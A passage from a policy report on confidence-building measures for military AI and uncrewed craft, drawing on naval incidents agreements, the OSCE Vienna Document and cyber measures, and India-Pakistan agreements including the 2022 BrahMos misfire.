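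CNAS reports that Chinese warships have risked collision with American ones several times despite the memorandum, and cites press reports of a near miss in 2018 and an unsafe pass in the Taiwan Strait in 2023. These cases show that ships sometimes break the rules, but not how often, because the press rarely reports encounters in which both ships follow them.

The greatest difference from 1972 may be in whether the two sides keep meeting, rather than in the text. Soviet and American admirals kept meeting when relations were bad, but Shugart writes that Beijing tends to treat military contacts as a reward for less hostile American behaviour. If so, a review of incidents is least likely to happen just after a serious one.

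### Three drones and the rules that missed them

In December 2016 a Chinese navy ship picked up an American underwater drone in the South China Sea while the survey ship that had launched it was preparing to recover it. Under the 2014 memorandum, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels without consent. But the memorandum's definition of a military vessel relies partly on Article 29 of the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, under which a warship has a crew subject to military discipline. Shugart concludes that the memorandum seems to exclude uncrewed craft, as does *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* by Founders Pledge, a funder of the CNAS work. Washington demanded the drone back, and China returned it within days. The incident was easy to settle because the drone was unarmed, nobody had been aboard, and China could reverse the seizure.

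Iran went further in June 2019, when it shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. Iran said the drone had entered its airspace, while the United States said it was over international waters. The two countries had no incidents agreement, so they had no annual meeting where they could compare flight tracks, and Iran was not part of the Pacific code. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off because, he said, the expected deaths would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

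On 14 March 2023, Russian fighters intercepted an American MQ-9 drone over the Black Sea. One dumped fuel and flew in front of the drone, then struck it, and the drone went down. Shugart believes the Russian pilot would have violated the 1972 agreement if the drone had had a crew. The agreement defines aircraft as manned, so the pilot broke none of its rules, although they were meant to prevent this kind of danger. The American and Russian defence ministers spoke by telephone the next day, and the incident remained a diplomatic dispute.

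Updating the definitions would close an obvious gap but might not have saved this drone. CNAS doubts that any confidence-building measure would have, because a state that wants to interfere with a drone can break the rule. A clear rule would still have given the Americans a specific breach to raise at the next review, with the drone's video as evidence.

Restraint was easier in all three cases because no one was killed or injured, but the cases are not a representative sample. CSIS's *Unmanned Aerial Systems' Influences on Conflict Escalation Dynamics* maps numerous military incidents involving drones, including some in the wars in Syria and Yemen. In all three cases, people deliberately acted against a machine, and no machine did something its owner had not intended. A government that showed restraint after losing its own drone might react very differently if a rival's drone rammed a ship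 with 300 sailors aboard.

### An incidents agreement for autonomous craft

In 2021, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous military systems. Their paper for CNAS uses the 1972 US-Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement and maritime prize law as models. Prize law set out which vessels warships and privateers could attack, how they had to identify themselves and how they had to treat captured crews and cargo. States had to settle these rules before ships sailed because captains at sea were largely on their own. A state that deploys an autonomous boat also needs to settle its rules in advance, because the boat may lose its radio link.

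On this view, the best rules are self-enforcing because breaking them hurts the violator. An army that refuses to take prisoners gives its enemies a reason to fight to the end, and a driver who picks the wrong side of the road risks a crash. A state could therefore announce how its autonomous craft will pass other vessels and invite others to do the same, even without negotiations. This works only when both sides want to avoid a collision.

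In February 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, called for confidence-building measures with the United States that would cover military AI, and cited the 1972 agreement as an example.

In 2024 CNAS proposed steps for applying the idea in the Indo-Pacific. The United States would first declare that it will apply the existing rules to its uncrewed craft, and allies such as Japan, Australia and the Philippines would make matching declarations. The United States would then negotiate small amendments with China, mainly so that the existing texts cover uncrewed craft. More ambitious measures would follow, including radio frequencies on which crewed ships can reach uncrewed ones and a promise not to blind the sensors of uncrewed craft or jam their control links. The 2014 memorandum already discourages crews from shining lights at a bridge or lasers at people, but those provisions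 don't protect drones, which have no bridge or crew aboard.

The proposal covers remotely piloted and autonomous craft alike, because a rival cannot tell them apart. CNAS sorts possible subjects for rules by whether the other side could check compliance:

| Feature of an uncrewed craft | Can a rival check it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Position, speed and altitude | Usually | Sensors can track the craft if they can detect it |
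| Markings and lights | Yes | They are visible |
| Broadcast identity and position | Yes | A rival can compare them with its own sensor data |
| Whether it carries weapons | For some craft | Visual inspection may be enough |
| Remote control or autonomy | No | The difference is in the software |
| Response to an attack | No | It depends on programming or operators' training |
| Number of craft in an area | Not reliably | Many are small and hard to detect |
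| Which state controls it | Not reliably | Several states may have bought the same model |

The table weakens the case for marking craft by their level of autonomy, since a rival could not check the mark. Marks that identify the owner would be more useful, because a false one is easier to expose when the craft returns to port. CNAS departs from its own advice when it recommends a mutual promise to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed craft, since it lists the presence of such weapons among the things a rival cannot readily verify.

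Shugart suggests that states agree on a signal for announcing that an AI-controlled craft has "gone rogue", meaning that its operators have lost control of it. A ship that cannot manoeuvre already shows two red lights, one above the other, so that others keep out of its way. If the patrol aircraft over the disputed reef had broadcast an equivalent warning before the collision, the other government would have had reason to doubt that it was deliberate. But a fault that disables the controls may also disable the transmitter, and a state could send a craft to intrude deliberately and claim that it had malfunctioned. An owner might also keep quiet for fear that a rival would collect the helpless craft and take it apart.

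Rules on recovery would ease that fear. The simplest rule would extend to uncrewed craft the existing ban on salvage without consent, so that whoever finds a drifting drone reports it and leaves the owner to retrieve it. Coastal states would want an exception for drones that block a shipping lane or wash up on their shores.

Responsibility for malfunctions is harder to settle. CNAS raises the question of how states might share what they learn from accidents, and the naval attachés and annual meeting used under the 1972 agreement would be an obvious route. Older kinds of evidence, such as video from another ship, can show that an autonomous boat turned left into that ship's path, but only the owner's logs can show why, and the owner may prefer not to hand them over. An agreement could avoid this problem by making a state answerable for whatever its craft does, intended or not, and letting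 it produce the logs in its defence.

### What happens to such rules in a crisis

CNAS tested its measures in 2023 with a wargame set in 2030, in which American and Chinese forces with large numbers of autonomous craft faced each other around the Spratly Islands. According to Founders Pledge, groups of participants played the crisis with different measures in place. Shugart concluded from such exercises that the measures may be ineffective once a crisis is fully under way. Governments might then choose drones for risky moves, using them as a "half-rung" on the escalation ladder, in CNAS's term. CNAS therefore expects the measures to help mostly before a crisis, by reducing the everyday incidents that could start one.

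A rule can also make matters worse. A government that catches its rival breaking one may feel entitled to respond in kind, and a breach of one measure can weaken compliance with the rest. Negotiation can also reduce trust. China generally wants trust before verification, whereas Western governments hope that verification will produce trust, and Shugart warns that an American declaration made without Beijing might make it more suspicious. Even if everyone complied, a navy might still be tempted to crowd a rival's drone without breaking the rules, to learn how its software reacts, because that would be useful to know before a war.

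The exit clause is the most doubtful part of the design. CNAS would let either side exempt its uncrewed craft from everything except the nuclear promise, at any time and for any length of time. This makes the measures easier to sign. But in 1980 American officials worried that postponing even one meeting would let Moscow treat the agreement as void, so they kept the meeting, where they could also raise complaints. If either side can suspend the measures whenever it likes, neither has to explain itself when relations worsen. A better clause would let states suspend particular rules with notice, but require them to keep the reporting channel and the annual review.

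Civilian regulators may fill some of the gaps without any deal between rivals. In early 2024 the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency for shipping, planned voluntary guidance for autonomous ships in 2025 and mandatory rules in 2028. The 1972 agreement and the Pacific codes all rely on the collision regulations, so clear civilian rules on lights, signals and the duties of remote operators would give navies a common starting point. Those rules would not settle what a warship may do to a drone spying on it.

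## Europe's exchange of military and cyber information

Naval rules apply once two ships are close enough to endanger each other. On land, European states have tried to start earlier by telling one another what their armies own and how they plan to use it. This practice began in 1975 with a promise to announce large exercises and grew into the Vienna Document, a set of confidence-building measures among the 57 states of the OSCE, a regional security organisation. Since 2013 the same states have applied parts of the method to cyber security, a close precedent for military AI because both largely involve software.

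### From Helsinki to the Vienna Document

In the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, the 35 states of the CSCE, the conference that later became the OSCE, agreed to announce exercises of more than 25,000 troops. Most of the remaining measures, including notice of other major troop movements, were optional. In the Soviet Union, the measures covered only a strip 250 kilometres deep, which left out most of European Russia.

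The Stockholm conference, which ran from January 1984 to 1986, extended the area covered to the Ural Mountains. It also let states inspect each other's exercises, and the host could not refuse. OSCE's *Vienna Document 1990* built on the Stockholm measures, adding a yearly exchange of data on forces and budgets and a procedure for unusual military activity. After several revisions, the current edition took effect on 1 December 2011 and ended an 11-year deadlock over modernising the measures, according to OSCE's *Vienna Document 2011*. It is politically binding but not a treaty.

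| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exercises that require notice | More than 25,000 troops | 13,000 troops or 300 tanks | 9,000 troops, 250 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
| Length of notice | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Exercises open to observers | At the host's choice | 17,000 troops | 13,000 troops, 300 tanks, 500 armoured combat vehicles or 250 artillery pieces |
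| Inspections each state must accept | None | Three a year | Three a year, plus visits to check data on units |

The 2011 edition requires notice when an exercise reaches any one of the four thresholds. The notice gives the exercise's purpose, dates, area and participating forces. States may hold an exercise of more than 40,000 troops only once in three years, which is one of the few limits on behaviour in a text that mostly deals with information.

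A state that doubts a neighbour's account can ask to inspect the area. The host must reply within 24 hours and admit the inspectors within 36 hours of the request, and they then have 48 hours to inspect. A host has to accept only three inspections a year, which is few for a country as large as Russia, and the first states to ask use up the quota.

Governments also have an incentive to stay just below fixed thresholds. For their Zapad exercise in 2017, Russia and Belarus declared 12,700 troops, 300 fewer than would have required them to invite observers. Western governments believed the true figure was far higher. The rules also exempt snap exercises, which commanders order without warning their own troops, from the 42 days' notice. The state has to give notice of these only when they begin.

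Two treaties originally supported the Vienna Document. *Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control* (von Arx, 2012) describes interlocking agreements in which the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited heavy weapons, the Open Skies Treaty allowed observation flights, and the Vienna Document covered exercises and data. Reporting a false number under one agreement was riskier when inspectors or aircraft operating under another might expose it.

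### Ukraine's requests to Russia

Chapter III of the Vienna Document lets any state ask another to explain unscheduled and militarily significant activity by its forces outside their normal peacetime locations. The other state has 48 hours to reply. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the state that asked can call a meeting, and then a joint session of the OSCE's Permanent Council and its Forum for Security Co-operation.

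States used the Vienna Document often when the war in Ukraine began in 2014. By October, 27 states had taken part in 19 verification actions in Ukraine, and 11 had taken part in five in Russia, according to the encyclopedia article *Vienna Document*. In April, separatists in Sloviansk seized a German-led team of inspectors and held it for eight days. The visits gave outside governments a first-hand view of the places inspectors reached, but the five in Russia could cover little of its roughly 2,000-kilometre border with Ukraine.

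Chapter III faced a harder test in 2021. UNIAN's *Russia refuses to explain military buildup at Ukraine borders* reports that on 30 March the head of Ukraine's armed forces said Russia had placed 28 battalion tactical groups near the border and in occupied territory. Each group normally has several hundred soldiers and its own artillery. Ukraine invoked the procedure on 7 April, according to Rubryka's *Escalation in the east*, but Russia gave no substantive reply. Ukraine held consultations with 39 states on 10 April, which Russia did not attend, according to Ukraine's statement in the records of the OSCE (2021). The joint session followed on 14 April. The UK government's *OSCE joint FSC-PC meeting under Vienna Document Chapter 3* quotes Moscow's explanation that it "sees no reason for the implementation of procedures".

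On 29 April the US Mission to the OSCE said it was "difficult to believe" that the Russian exercises had been too small to require notice. It added that their size did not matter, because the paragraph on unusual activity has no numerical threshold. In another statement, the mission said Russia had called its activities "routine" and "planned" and had referred questions to its defence ministry's public website.

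Ukraine invoked Chapter III again on 11 February 2022. Foreign Minister Dmytro Kuleba asked for the purpose, exact location and end date of the activity, and for the units and types of equipment involved, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Triggers Risk Reduction Measure Through OSCE*. This time Russia replied that it was not conducting any "unusual" activities, though it said in a statement carried by the Russian website Embassy Life that it could have ignored the request because of its wording on Crimea. The invasion began 13 days after Ukraine's request.

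Belarus, which was hosting a large joint exercise with Russia that month, answered questions by saying that the forces were under the threshold. The article *Vienna Document* reports that Estonia was not satisfied. Like Russia's reply, the Belarusian one avoided the question, since Chapter III applies to an activity of any size. A state can therefore use a numerical threshold elsewhere in a code as an excuse for not answering, unless the clause on questions explicitly rules this out.

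Other governments could not have told from Russia's responses under the procedure alone which of its military build-ups would end in an attack. In April 2021 Russia refused to attend, then announced on 22 April that its troops would return to their bases. In February 2022 it denied doing anything unusual, then invaded.

The procedure still had some use. It let 39 states compare information within three days of the request, and the Swedish chair sent a detailed report to all OSCE members, including those without spy satellites. It also produced a list of specific questions that Russia had declined to answer. It could have done more if Ukraine had been misreading a real exercise, because Russia would then have had good reason to name an end date.

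### What remains of the Vienna Document

In the 2011 edition, states promised to reissue the document at least every five years (OSCE Magazine, 2012), but they have not done so. Full updates stopped with the war in 2014, other states' proposals for lower thresholds failed to win agreement, and Russia objected in 2020. In October 2021 the United States complained that even a reissue faced obstruction, but acknowledged that Russia was not the only state to ignore its commitments or apply them selectively (OSCE, 2021).

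The supporting treaties have largely broken down. The United States left Open Skies in 2020 and Russia left in 2021. Russia withdrew from the treaty on conventional forces in November 2023, and NATO's members suspended it in response. The Vienna Document is the only one of these agreements that Russia has not formally left, but this means little in practice, because a state can stop cooperating with a voluntary text without withdrawing from it. PIR Center (2022), a Russian institute, calls the document one of the few existing mechanisms for military cooperation in Europe and includes technology among the reasons to reform it.

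An annex on military AI would need Russia's consent, because the OSCE works by consensus. A smaller group of states could adopt one sooner, but it would leave out Russia, the country most of them worry about.

### Sixteen measures for cyber security

OSCE states agreed on 11 voluntary cyber measures in 2013 and five more in 2016. In 2017 they decided to stop adding measures for the time being and work on those they had. *The State of Cyber Confidence-Building Measures* (Pleil, 2025) rates 11 of the 16 as widely implemented, although one of these, on terminology, counts only for its initial phase. Four have seen limited use, and there was too little data to rate one.

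The best-known measure is a directory of people whom states can contact about a cyber incident. Each state typically names a technical expert in its computer emergency response team and a diplomat in its foreign ministry. About 60% of states had named someone by 2015, and all but one have now. States must report changes within 30 days.

Twice a year the OSCE secretariat checks whether the contacts respond. In a simple check, they have to confirm their details within 24 hours. In a harder one, they have 48 hours to deal with a fictional cross-border incident. The secretariat then gives all states anonymised figures on participation and response times. These checks are a modest form of verification, since they test whether a channel works but not whether states would tell the truth over it.

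States can send sensitive messages through the OSCE Communications Network, a secure computer link between capitals that already carried military notices when they approved it for cyber matters in 2017. Nine standard templates cover tasks such as reporting an incident, requesting information, expressing concern or asking for consultations, so officials in a hurry do not have to draft the wording themselves.

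When a state suspects another of an attack but has incomplete evidence, consultations let it ask privately for an explanation, or for the activity to stop, without accusing anyone in public. Germany and Switzerland led the work on a procedure, and states practised it in exercises in 2024 and 2025, but no state has yet used it in a real case. Pleil still rates the measure as widely implemented because the procedures exist and states practise them, so her ratings are a better guide to preparation than to behaviour in a crisis.

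The exchange of national views has been less orderly. By 2019 states had put more than 200 documents on an internal platform, but its use has since declined somewhat. National experts meet up to four times a year, one more than the text requires, and update each other on threats, laws and strategies. Serbia led the compilation of a glossary of more than 2,000 terms from national documents. The states originally planned to agree on common definitions afterwards, but gave this up because their disagreements over words reflected political ones.

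Much of the progress came from a scheme in which one or more states volunteer to develop a particular measure. Pleil identified 26 sponsors for 11 of the 16 measures. The United States, for example, sponsored the measure behind the templates. The scheme avoids a common problem with voluntary texts, which is that no state carries out a task they have all accepted. Some of the apparent success would have happened anyway, though, because states joined the main convention on cybercrime for their own reasons and their membership counts towards the measure on national laws.

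### The cyber channels in real incidents

The secretariat does not record how often states use the contact points, so the evidence is limited to cases that governments chose to make public. Kazakhstan requested information from another state during an incident. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the Czech Republic warned others about malicious activity against hospitals. Germany has shared information on major incidents since May 2022, including a 2023 attack on a company that provides computer services to local authorities in North Rhine-Westphalia.

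The Czech and German messages warned others with the same problem. Asking a suspected attacker for an explanation is harder, and there is no record of the system being used for this. In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from Ukraine to companies around the world. On the morning of the 2022 invasion, an attack disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network in Ukraine and cut the remote connection to thousands of German wind turbines. Western governments blamed Russia for both. The OSCE's consultation measure existed both times, but states had not yet rehearsed it.

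A victim may have good reasons not to request consultations. The request can reveal what its investigators know, and a guilty government will probably deny everything, as Russia did about its troops. Neither attack led to a war between Russia and a NATO country, but the consultation measure was not the reason.

The contact network has at least outlived some bilateral arrangements. The United States and Russia had their own cyber channels, including links between their emergency response teams and a direct telephone line between senior officials. According to Pleil, these existed until Russia's intervention in Ukraine in 2014. Work on the OSCE measures has continued since the full-scale invasion, even though most other cooperation has broken down. A regional organisation can keep a directory up to date when two of its members have stopped talking to each other, because the other members still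 need it.

### From cyber security to military AI

The regional measures also preceded the global ones. UN expert reports in 2013 and 2015 recommended national contact points and a directory of them, according to *Confidence-Building Measures* (2026) by the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR). The OSCE adopted its own contact points in 2013, but UN members agreed on a set of global measures only in 2023. They have since created a worldwide directory and agreed on a permanent forum for cyber security, according to UNIDIR's *Unpacking Open Ended Working Group on ICT Security* (2026). A region that wants contact points for military AI does not have to wait for a global agreement.

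UNIDIR's *From Cyberspace to AI* (Lopez Conte, 2026), published in September, examines the lessons of cyber diplomacy for military AI, including confidence building and accountability. Vignard had earlier asked, in *Promoting Responsible State Behavior on the Use of AI*, whether the UN's combination of international law, norms, confidence-building measures and training would be enough for military AI, or whether it had proved too slow and left out engineers and companies. UNIDIR's *The evolving road from dial ups to qubits* finds that even the overlap between AI and cyber security does not fit clearly into the existing cyber framework.

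Cyber and AI are alike in ways that matter for a code. In both fields, the same program may serve civilian and military users, and private companies hold much of the expertise. Pleil notes that cyber budgets do not divide neatly into offensive and defensive spending, and AI budgets have the same problem. Romansky adds that, particularly with AI, even a system's developers may be unable to explain how it reached a result, so an honest contact point might have no answer to give.

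Cyber contact points also have a common enemy in criminals, whom emergency response teams deal with every day. A warning about malware that attacks hospitals helps the recipient without hurting the sender. Military AI offers fewer exchanges of this kind. A warning that a drone's software mistakes fishing boats for warships may prevent an accident, but a rival could also use it to fool the drone. Contact points for AI would probably be used less than those for cyber security, so regular checks would be more important for finding telephone numbers that no longer work.

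Military AI often leaves physical evidence, unlike a cyberattack, which may pass through computers in several countries under a false identity. A drone that crosses a border can be tracked on radar and may leave wreckage, so the neighbouring country has something definite to ask about, even if the drone's owner denies sending it. Consultations might therefore work better for uncrewed aircraft than they have for malware.

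States have spent years discussing definitions in talks on autonomous weapons, with little effect in Romansky's view. A regional code could instead let each government describe its systems in its own terms and publish the list, as the OSCE states did for cyber security. Of the 57 OSCE states, 35 have or are developing scales that rank cyber incidents by seriousness. Neighbours could use a similar scale to signal whether they regard a lost drone as a technical fault or a matter for ministers.

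Some of the states that disagree most still support discussion of military AI. UNIDIR opened a centre on AI, peace and security in the summer of 2026 with money from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, according to Boston 25 News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI*. But funding a research centre demands much less of these states than answering a neighbour's questions within 48 hours.

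### A notice without a troop threshold

Suppose two neighbouring states want to notify each other of exercises with AI-enabled forces, and one plans to fly 600 drones with 40 operators. That force is substantial, but it is far below the Vienna Document's threshold of 9,000 troops and may include none of the tanks or artillery that the document also counts. The other state might learn of the exercise only when the drones appeared on radar.

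A replacement threshold could add up all drone launches by one command over a week within 50 kilometres of the border. If the threshold were instead a set number of drones per group, say 100, a commander could avoid it by dividing 600 drones into groups of 90. Small drones are also hard to count from a distance, so the notice would give the area and hours of the flights. The neighbour could then see when a drone flew outside the announced area, even if it could not count every drone.

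There is no natural numerical threshold for a new level of autonomy. If every software update required notice, a single drone unit might send a notice every week, and nobody would read them. A better trigger would be a change that takes a particular decision away from the operator, such as choosing a target, opening fire or continuing a mission after losing radio contact. The table sets out one version, with illustrative numbers.

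| Activity | What would require notice | What the notice would contain | What the neighbour could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swarm exercise | 100 launches by one command in a week, within 50 km of the border | Area, hours, types of craft and a duty officer's number | Whether craft leave the area or fly at other times |
| New level of autonomy | First field use without an operator's approval for targeting or firing, or after loss of contact | The decision that changes, and what the craft does if another approaches or the radio fails | Only the craft's visible behaviour |
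| Live test | Any use of live weapons or jamming by an autonomous system within 50 km of the border | Area, hours, safety limits and how to request a halt | Explosions, jamming and any craft outside the area |

The notice about autonomy is the weakest, because a government could leave out its most secret system. It would still be useful where it describes visible behaviour. If a government states that its drone turns for home within ten minutes of losing contact, but the drone keeps flying towards a neighbour's coast for an hour, either the drone has a fault or the notice was wrong, and the neighbour can ask which without seeing the code.

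The 42-day rule suits an army that has to move tanks by rail, but software teams may change a test a few days beforehand. The neighbours could announce the area and dates 42 days ahead, send the technical description a week ahead, and report later changes at once. They should also drop the exemption for surprise exercises, which lets commanders test whether soldiers are ready at short notice. Drones don't require such tests. If their human operators do, the state could at least give notice when the exercise begins, whatever its size.

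A question about an unannounced build-up could follow the Vienna procedure, with 48 hours to answer and an explicit statement that no threshold applies. That is far too slow for incidents such as a collision between two drones, for which the neighbours would need duty officers who can answer within minutes. They should test this arrangement at night and on public holidays. The OSCE's 24-hour check would be a poor model for this, but its practice of reporting response times to every member is worth copying.

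Decision-support systems are hard to cover with a threshold because nothing visible happens when a headquarters starts using one. Persi Paoli and colleagues suggest that states publish their national rules for these systems as a relatively accessible starting point. The rules could say who may approve the software, what testing it needs and which recommendations a second officer has to review. A neighbouring state could not confirm that officers followed the rules, but it would know what to ask about after an incident.

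## India and Pakistan

India and Pakistan, two nuclear-armed states that fought for four days in May 2025, have made a handful of narrow military agreements since 1988 and still carry out at least some of them. They have no equivalent of the OSCE's secretariat, which keeps its members' contacts working when two of them fall out. The Indian missile that accidentally landed in Pakistan in 2022 and the fighting in 2025 show how far such agreements help and where rules for military AI would have to go further.

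### The agreements and their condition in 2026

On 31 December 1988 India and Pakistan promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations. Every 1 January they exchange lists of the sites that the promise protects. *Annual exchange of lists of nuclear installations and facilities* (Pakistan Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026) records the latest exchange, and *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (News On AIR, 2026) counts it as the 35th in a row, so the war in May 2025 did not interrupt the practice. The lists are a weak check, however. According to *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, a summary by NTI, an American nuclear-risk organisation, each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete. India has also proposed extending the promise to civilian and economic targets, but Pakistan has refused.

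Two more agreements followed on 6 April 1991. The *Agreement between Pakistan and India on Advance Notice on Military Exercises* (1991) aims to prevent crises caused by one side misreading the other's intentions. The armed forces avoid major exercises close to each other, and in any held within the set distances, the main force must not point towards the other country. Major exercises require 15 to 90 days' notice, according to Hindustan Times' *India protests Pakistan warship collision* (2026). At sea, warships and submarines must stay three nautical miles apart.

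The *Agreement between India and Pakistan on Prevention of Air Space Violations* requires combat aircraft to stay at least 10 kilometres from the other side's airspace, or 5 kilometres when they fly from eight named bases near the border. Unarmed transport aircraft may come as close as one kilometre. If an aircraft strays across by mistake, its country must investigate promptly and send the results to the other air force through diplomats. Urgent matters go over the hotline between the two army headquarters, which the directors-general of military operations use. The agreement was written with pilots in mind, since a request to cross the other country's airspace must include the captain's name and the size of the crew. It doesn't mention drones or missiles, but its definition of combat aircraft includes reconnaissance aircraft and does not require a crew, so either government could argue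 that it covers drones.

Vajiram & Ravi's *Agreement on Pre-notification of the ‘Flight Testing of Ballistic Missiles’* quotes the October 2005 agreement, which requires India and Pakistan to notify each other of ballistic missile tests at least three days before a five-day launch window. Launch sites must be at least 40 kilometres from the border, and the missile must not land within 70 kilometres of it. CASS, a Pakistani institute for aerospace and security studies, writes that Pakistan wanted the agreement to cover cruise missiles too, but India declined. A February 2007 agreement requires each government to warn the other immediately of an accident with its nuclear weapons that could spread radioactive fallout or start a nuclear war.

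| Arrangement | Main duty | Condition in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear installations (1988) | No attacks; yearly exchange of lists | Both sides exchanged lists on 1 January |
| Exercises (1991) | 15 to 90 days' notice; three nautical miles between warships | India invoked it in September after a collision |
| Airspace (1991) | Combat aircraft keep 10 km away | The 2025 fighting overrode it; everyday observance is unclear |
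| Ballistic missile tests (2005) | Three days' notice | A Pakistani adviser complains of missing notice for submarine missiles |
| Nuclear weapons accidents (2007) | Immediate warning | Unclear, as it ran for renewable five-year terms |
| Army hotline | Direct contact between senior officers | The two armies used it for the ceasefire in May 2025 |

India and Pakistan still use their 1991 agreement, sometimes to accuse each other of breaking it after a collision at sea. On 15 September 2026 the Indian destroyer INS Kolkata and the Pakistani warship PNS Hunain collided in the Arabian Sea, without major damage to the Kolkata. India blamed the Hunain's "dangerous overtaking manoeuvre", which it said broke the three-mile rule, according to Business Standard's *India rejects collision allegation, says Pak ship made dangerous move* (2026). ABP Live's *‘Unacceptable And Unprofessional’* (2026) reports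 Pakistan's reply that the Kolkata had manoeuvred aggressively during a Pakistani naval exercise. In 2011, after an Indian and a Pakistani warship brushed against each other, Pakistan accused India of violating the agreement, according to The Express Tribune's *Protest lodged*.

Two ships that collide are less than three miles apart, so a minimum distance alone cannot show which was at fault. A rule also has to say who gives way, as the 1972 US-Soviet agreement did for ships that shadow others, and an autonomous boat would need both rules in its program. Both governments complained about the collision to each other's diplomats and to the press. They did the same after a border shooting on 2 October, according to The Straits Times' *India, Pakistan summon top diplomats over border incident*. Pakistan says India killed two unarmed civilians, while India says its guards fired on people who had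 crossed illegally and posed a threat.

### The missile of March 2022

On 9 March 2022 the Indian Air Force accidentally launched an unarmed BrahMos, a supersonic cruise missile, into Pakistan. A cruise missile flies under power to its target, whereas a ballistic missile burns its fuel early and then coasts along an arc. Fakhar's *BrahMos misadventure* reports that the missile travelled about 124 kilometres inside Pakistan in roughly three minutes and 44 seconds before crashing. The crash damaged property but killed nobody. The Stimson Center's *Political Incentives Will Determine the Next India-Pakistan Missile Agreement* calls it the first time a cruise missile from one nuclear-armed state had landed in another.

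Pakistan's military made the incident public on 10 March and said that the missile had endangered airliners in both countries' airspace, according to Arms Control Association's *India Accidentally Fires Missile Into Pakistan*. India acknowledged the launch on 11 March, two days after the crash, and blamed a technical malfunction. Events between the crash and India's acknowledgement are less certain. BNN Bloomberg (2022) reported, citing people it did not name, that India had not used the hotline. It also reported that Pakistan had been preparing to launch a similar missile at India but held back because an initial assessment indicated that something was wrong.

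The two sides also disagree about whether India gave any warning, and nobody has produced a record that would settle the question. Unnamed Indian sources claimed that India had informed Pakistan well before the Pakistani press conference, but would not say when or at what level. CASS objects that none of India's official statements mentions such a message, and Pakistani officials said they had received no information by the hotline or any other route.

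India's explanation later changed. In August 2022 an inquiry found that three officers had departed from standard procedures, and the air force dismissed them, as Kadidal (2022) reported for the defence publisher Janes. One of them contested the findings. The air force replied that he had been in the launch vehicle and had witnessed what the operations officer did, according to Kazmi, who writes for another Pakistani institute. Pakistan asked for a joint inquiry and later complained that India had never responded. The Indian government told a court that the misfire could have led to a warlike situation, according to The Wire's *Misfired BrahMos Which Landed in Pakistan Could Have Led to Warlike Situation*.

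None of the existing agreements clearly covered the launch. The 2005 agreement applied only to ballistic missiles, and the BrahMos is a cruise missile. The agreement on nuclear accidents probably did not apply either, because the missile had no nuclear warhead, and the airspace rules were written for aircraft. Analysts responded by calling for advance notice of cruise missile tests as well, but the two countries had not agreed to this by 2024, according to the Stimson Center. Such an agreement would be worth having, but it would not have covered this launch, because no one can give three days' notice of an accident. India should have been required to report a stray missile immediately, whatever its type and whether or not it was armed.

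### How far the accident resembles an AI failure

The accident would have looked much the same to Pakistan if faulty software had launched the missile. Radar operators saw a fast object cross the border and had a few minutes to work out what it was. They could not tell whether someone in New Delhi had ordered the launch. India's position resembled that of the government in the case of the uncrewed aircraft over the disputed reef. A government whose machine has malfunctioned may not know why at first, and may prefer to say nothing until it does.

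India gave one explanation in March and a different one in August, even though the people involved were available to question. Investigators of a failure in AI software might need longer. A duty to report quickly should therefore allow a government to say that it does not yet know the cause, and to correct its account later without the other side treating the correction as proof of a lie.

An accident involving an autonomous aircraft could have a different cause from the BrahMos launch. Officers operated the BrahMos launch vehicle, despite its official name, the Mobile Autonomous Launcher, so an inquiry could compare their actions with written procedures. An autonomous aircraft might do something that no officer chose and no procedure covered. It could also keep making decisions after it crossed the border, whereas the BrahMos incident ended when the missile crashed. A software fault may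 also be present in every aircraft that received the same update, so a second and third intrusion could follow, which would look far more like an attack.

The circumstances were also unusually favourable, because there was no war or crisis, the missile was unarmed, and it hit nothing important. Shukla (2022) argues in *BrahMos can't be mistaken for nuclear-tipped missile* that Pakistan's air defences would almost certainly have recognised the type. He may be right, but an unnamed Pakistani official described the missile to Reuters as nuclear-capable, and recognising it would not have shown Pakistan why India fired it. Three years later India deliberately used BrahMos missiles against Pakistan, so a Pakistani officer who saw one cross the border today would have much less reason to suspect a mistake.

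### Four days in May 2025

On 22 April 2025, attackers killed 26 people, most of them tourists, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied the accusation and called for an impartial investigation. On 7 May, India struck targets in Pakistan and Pakistan-administered Kashmir, and Pakistan retaliated. The fighting spread to military installations in both countries before a ceasefire on 10 May, according to Arab News' *Pakistan nuclear adviser warns India may be moving toward first-strike posture* (2026).

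Both countries sent drones across the border, but most of the numbers come from the side defending against them. India's military said that Pakistan had launched 300 to 400 drones in a single night. Pakistan's military said on 8 May that it had shot down 25 Israeli-made Harops. The Harop is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. An operator can control it as it does this, so the use of Harops does not show that software chose what to attack.

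There is little firm evidence about the use of AI in the May fighting. Mehndiratta and Suryavanshi's *Battlefield of the future* relays the Indian government's claim that Akashteer, an automated system for controlling air defences and reporting what they detect, stopped every incoming projectile on 9 and 10 May. This is one side's claim about its own equipment, and even if it is accurate, it does not establish that AI made any of the decisions, because an automated system can follow fixed rules. AI may well have helped with surveillance, though that is different from choosing targets. South Asian Voices, a website on the region's security, reports that India put 140 AI-based systems along its northwestern border in October 2023, combining cameras and other sensors with radar and drone feeds. The May fighting is better evidence about drone use between nuclear-armed neighbours than about autonomy.

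The hotline helped to end the fighting. On the afternoon of 10 May, Pakistan's director-general of military operations telephoned his Indian counterpart, and they agreed to stop all firing at 5 p.m. Indian time, India's foreign secretary announced that evening. Arab News credits American diplomacy with the ceasefire, while India maintains that the two militaries arranged it directly. Both accounts could be partly true, since outside pressure can persuade a government to call, but the two militaries must still agree on when to stop firing.

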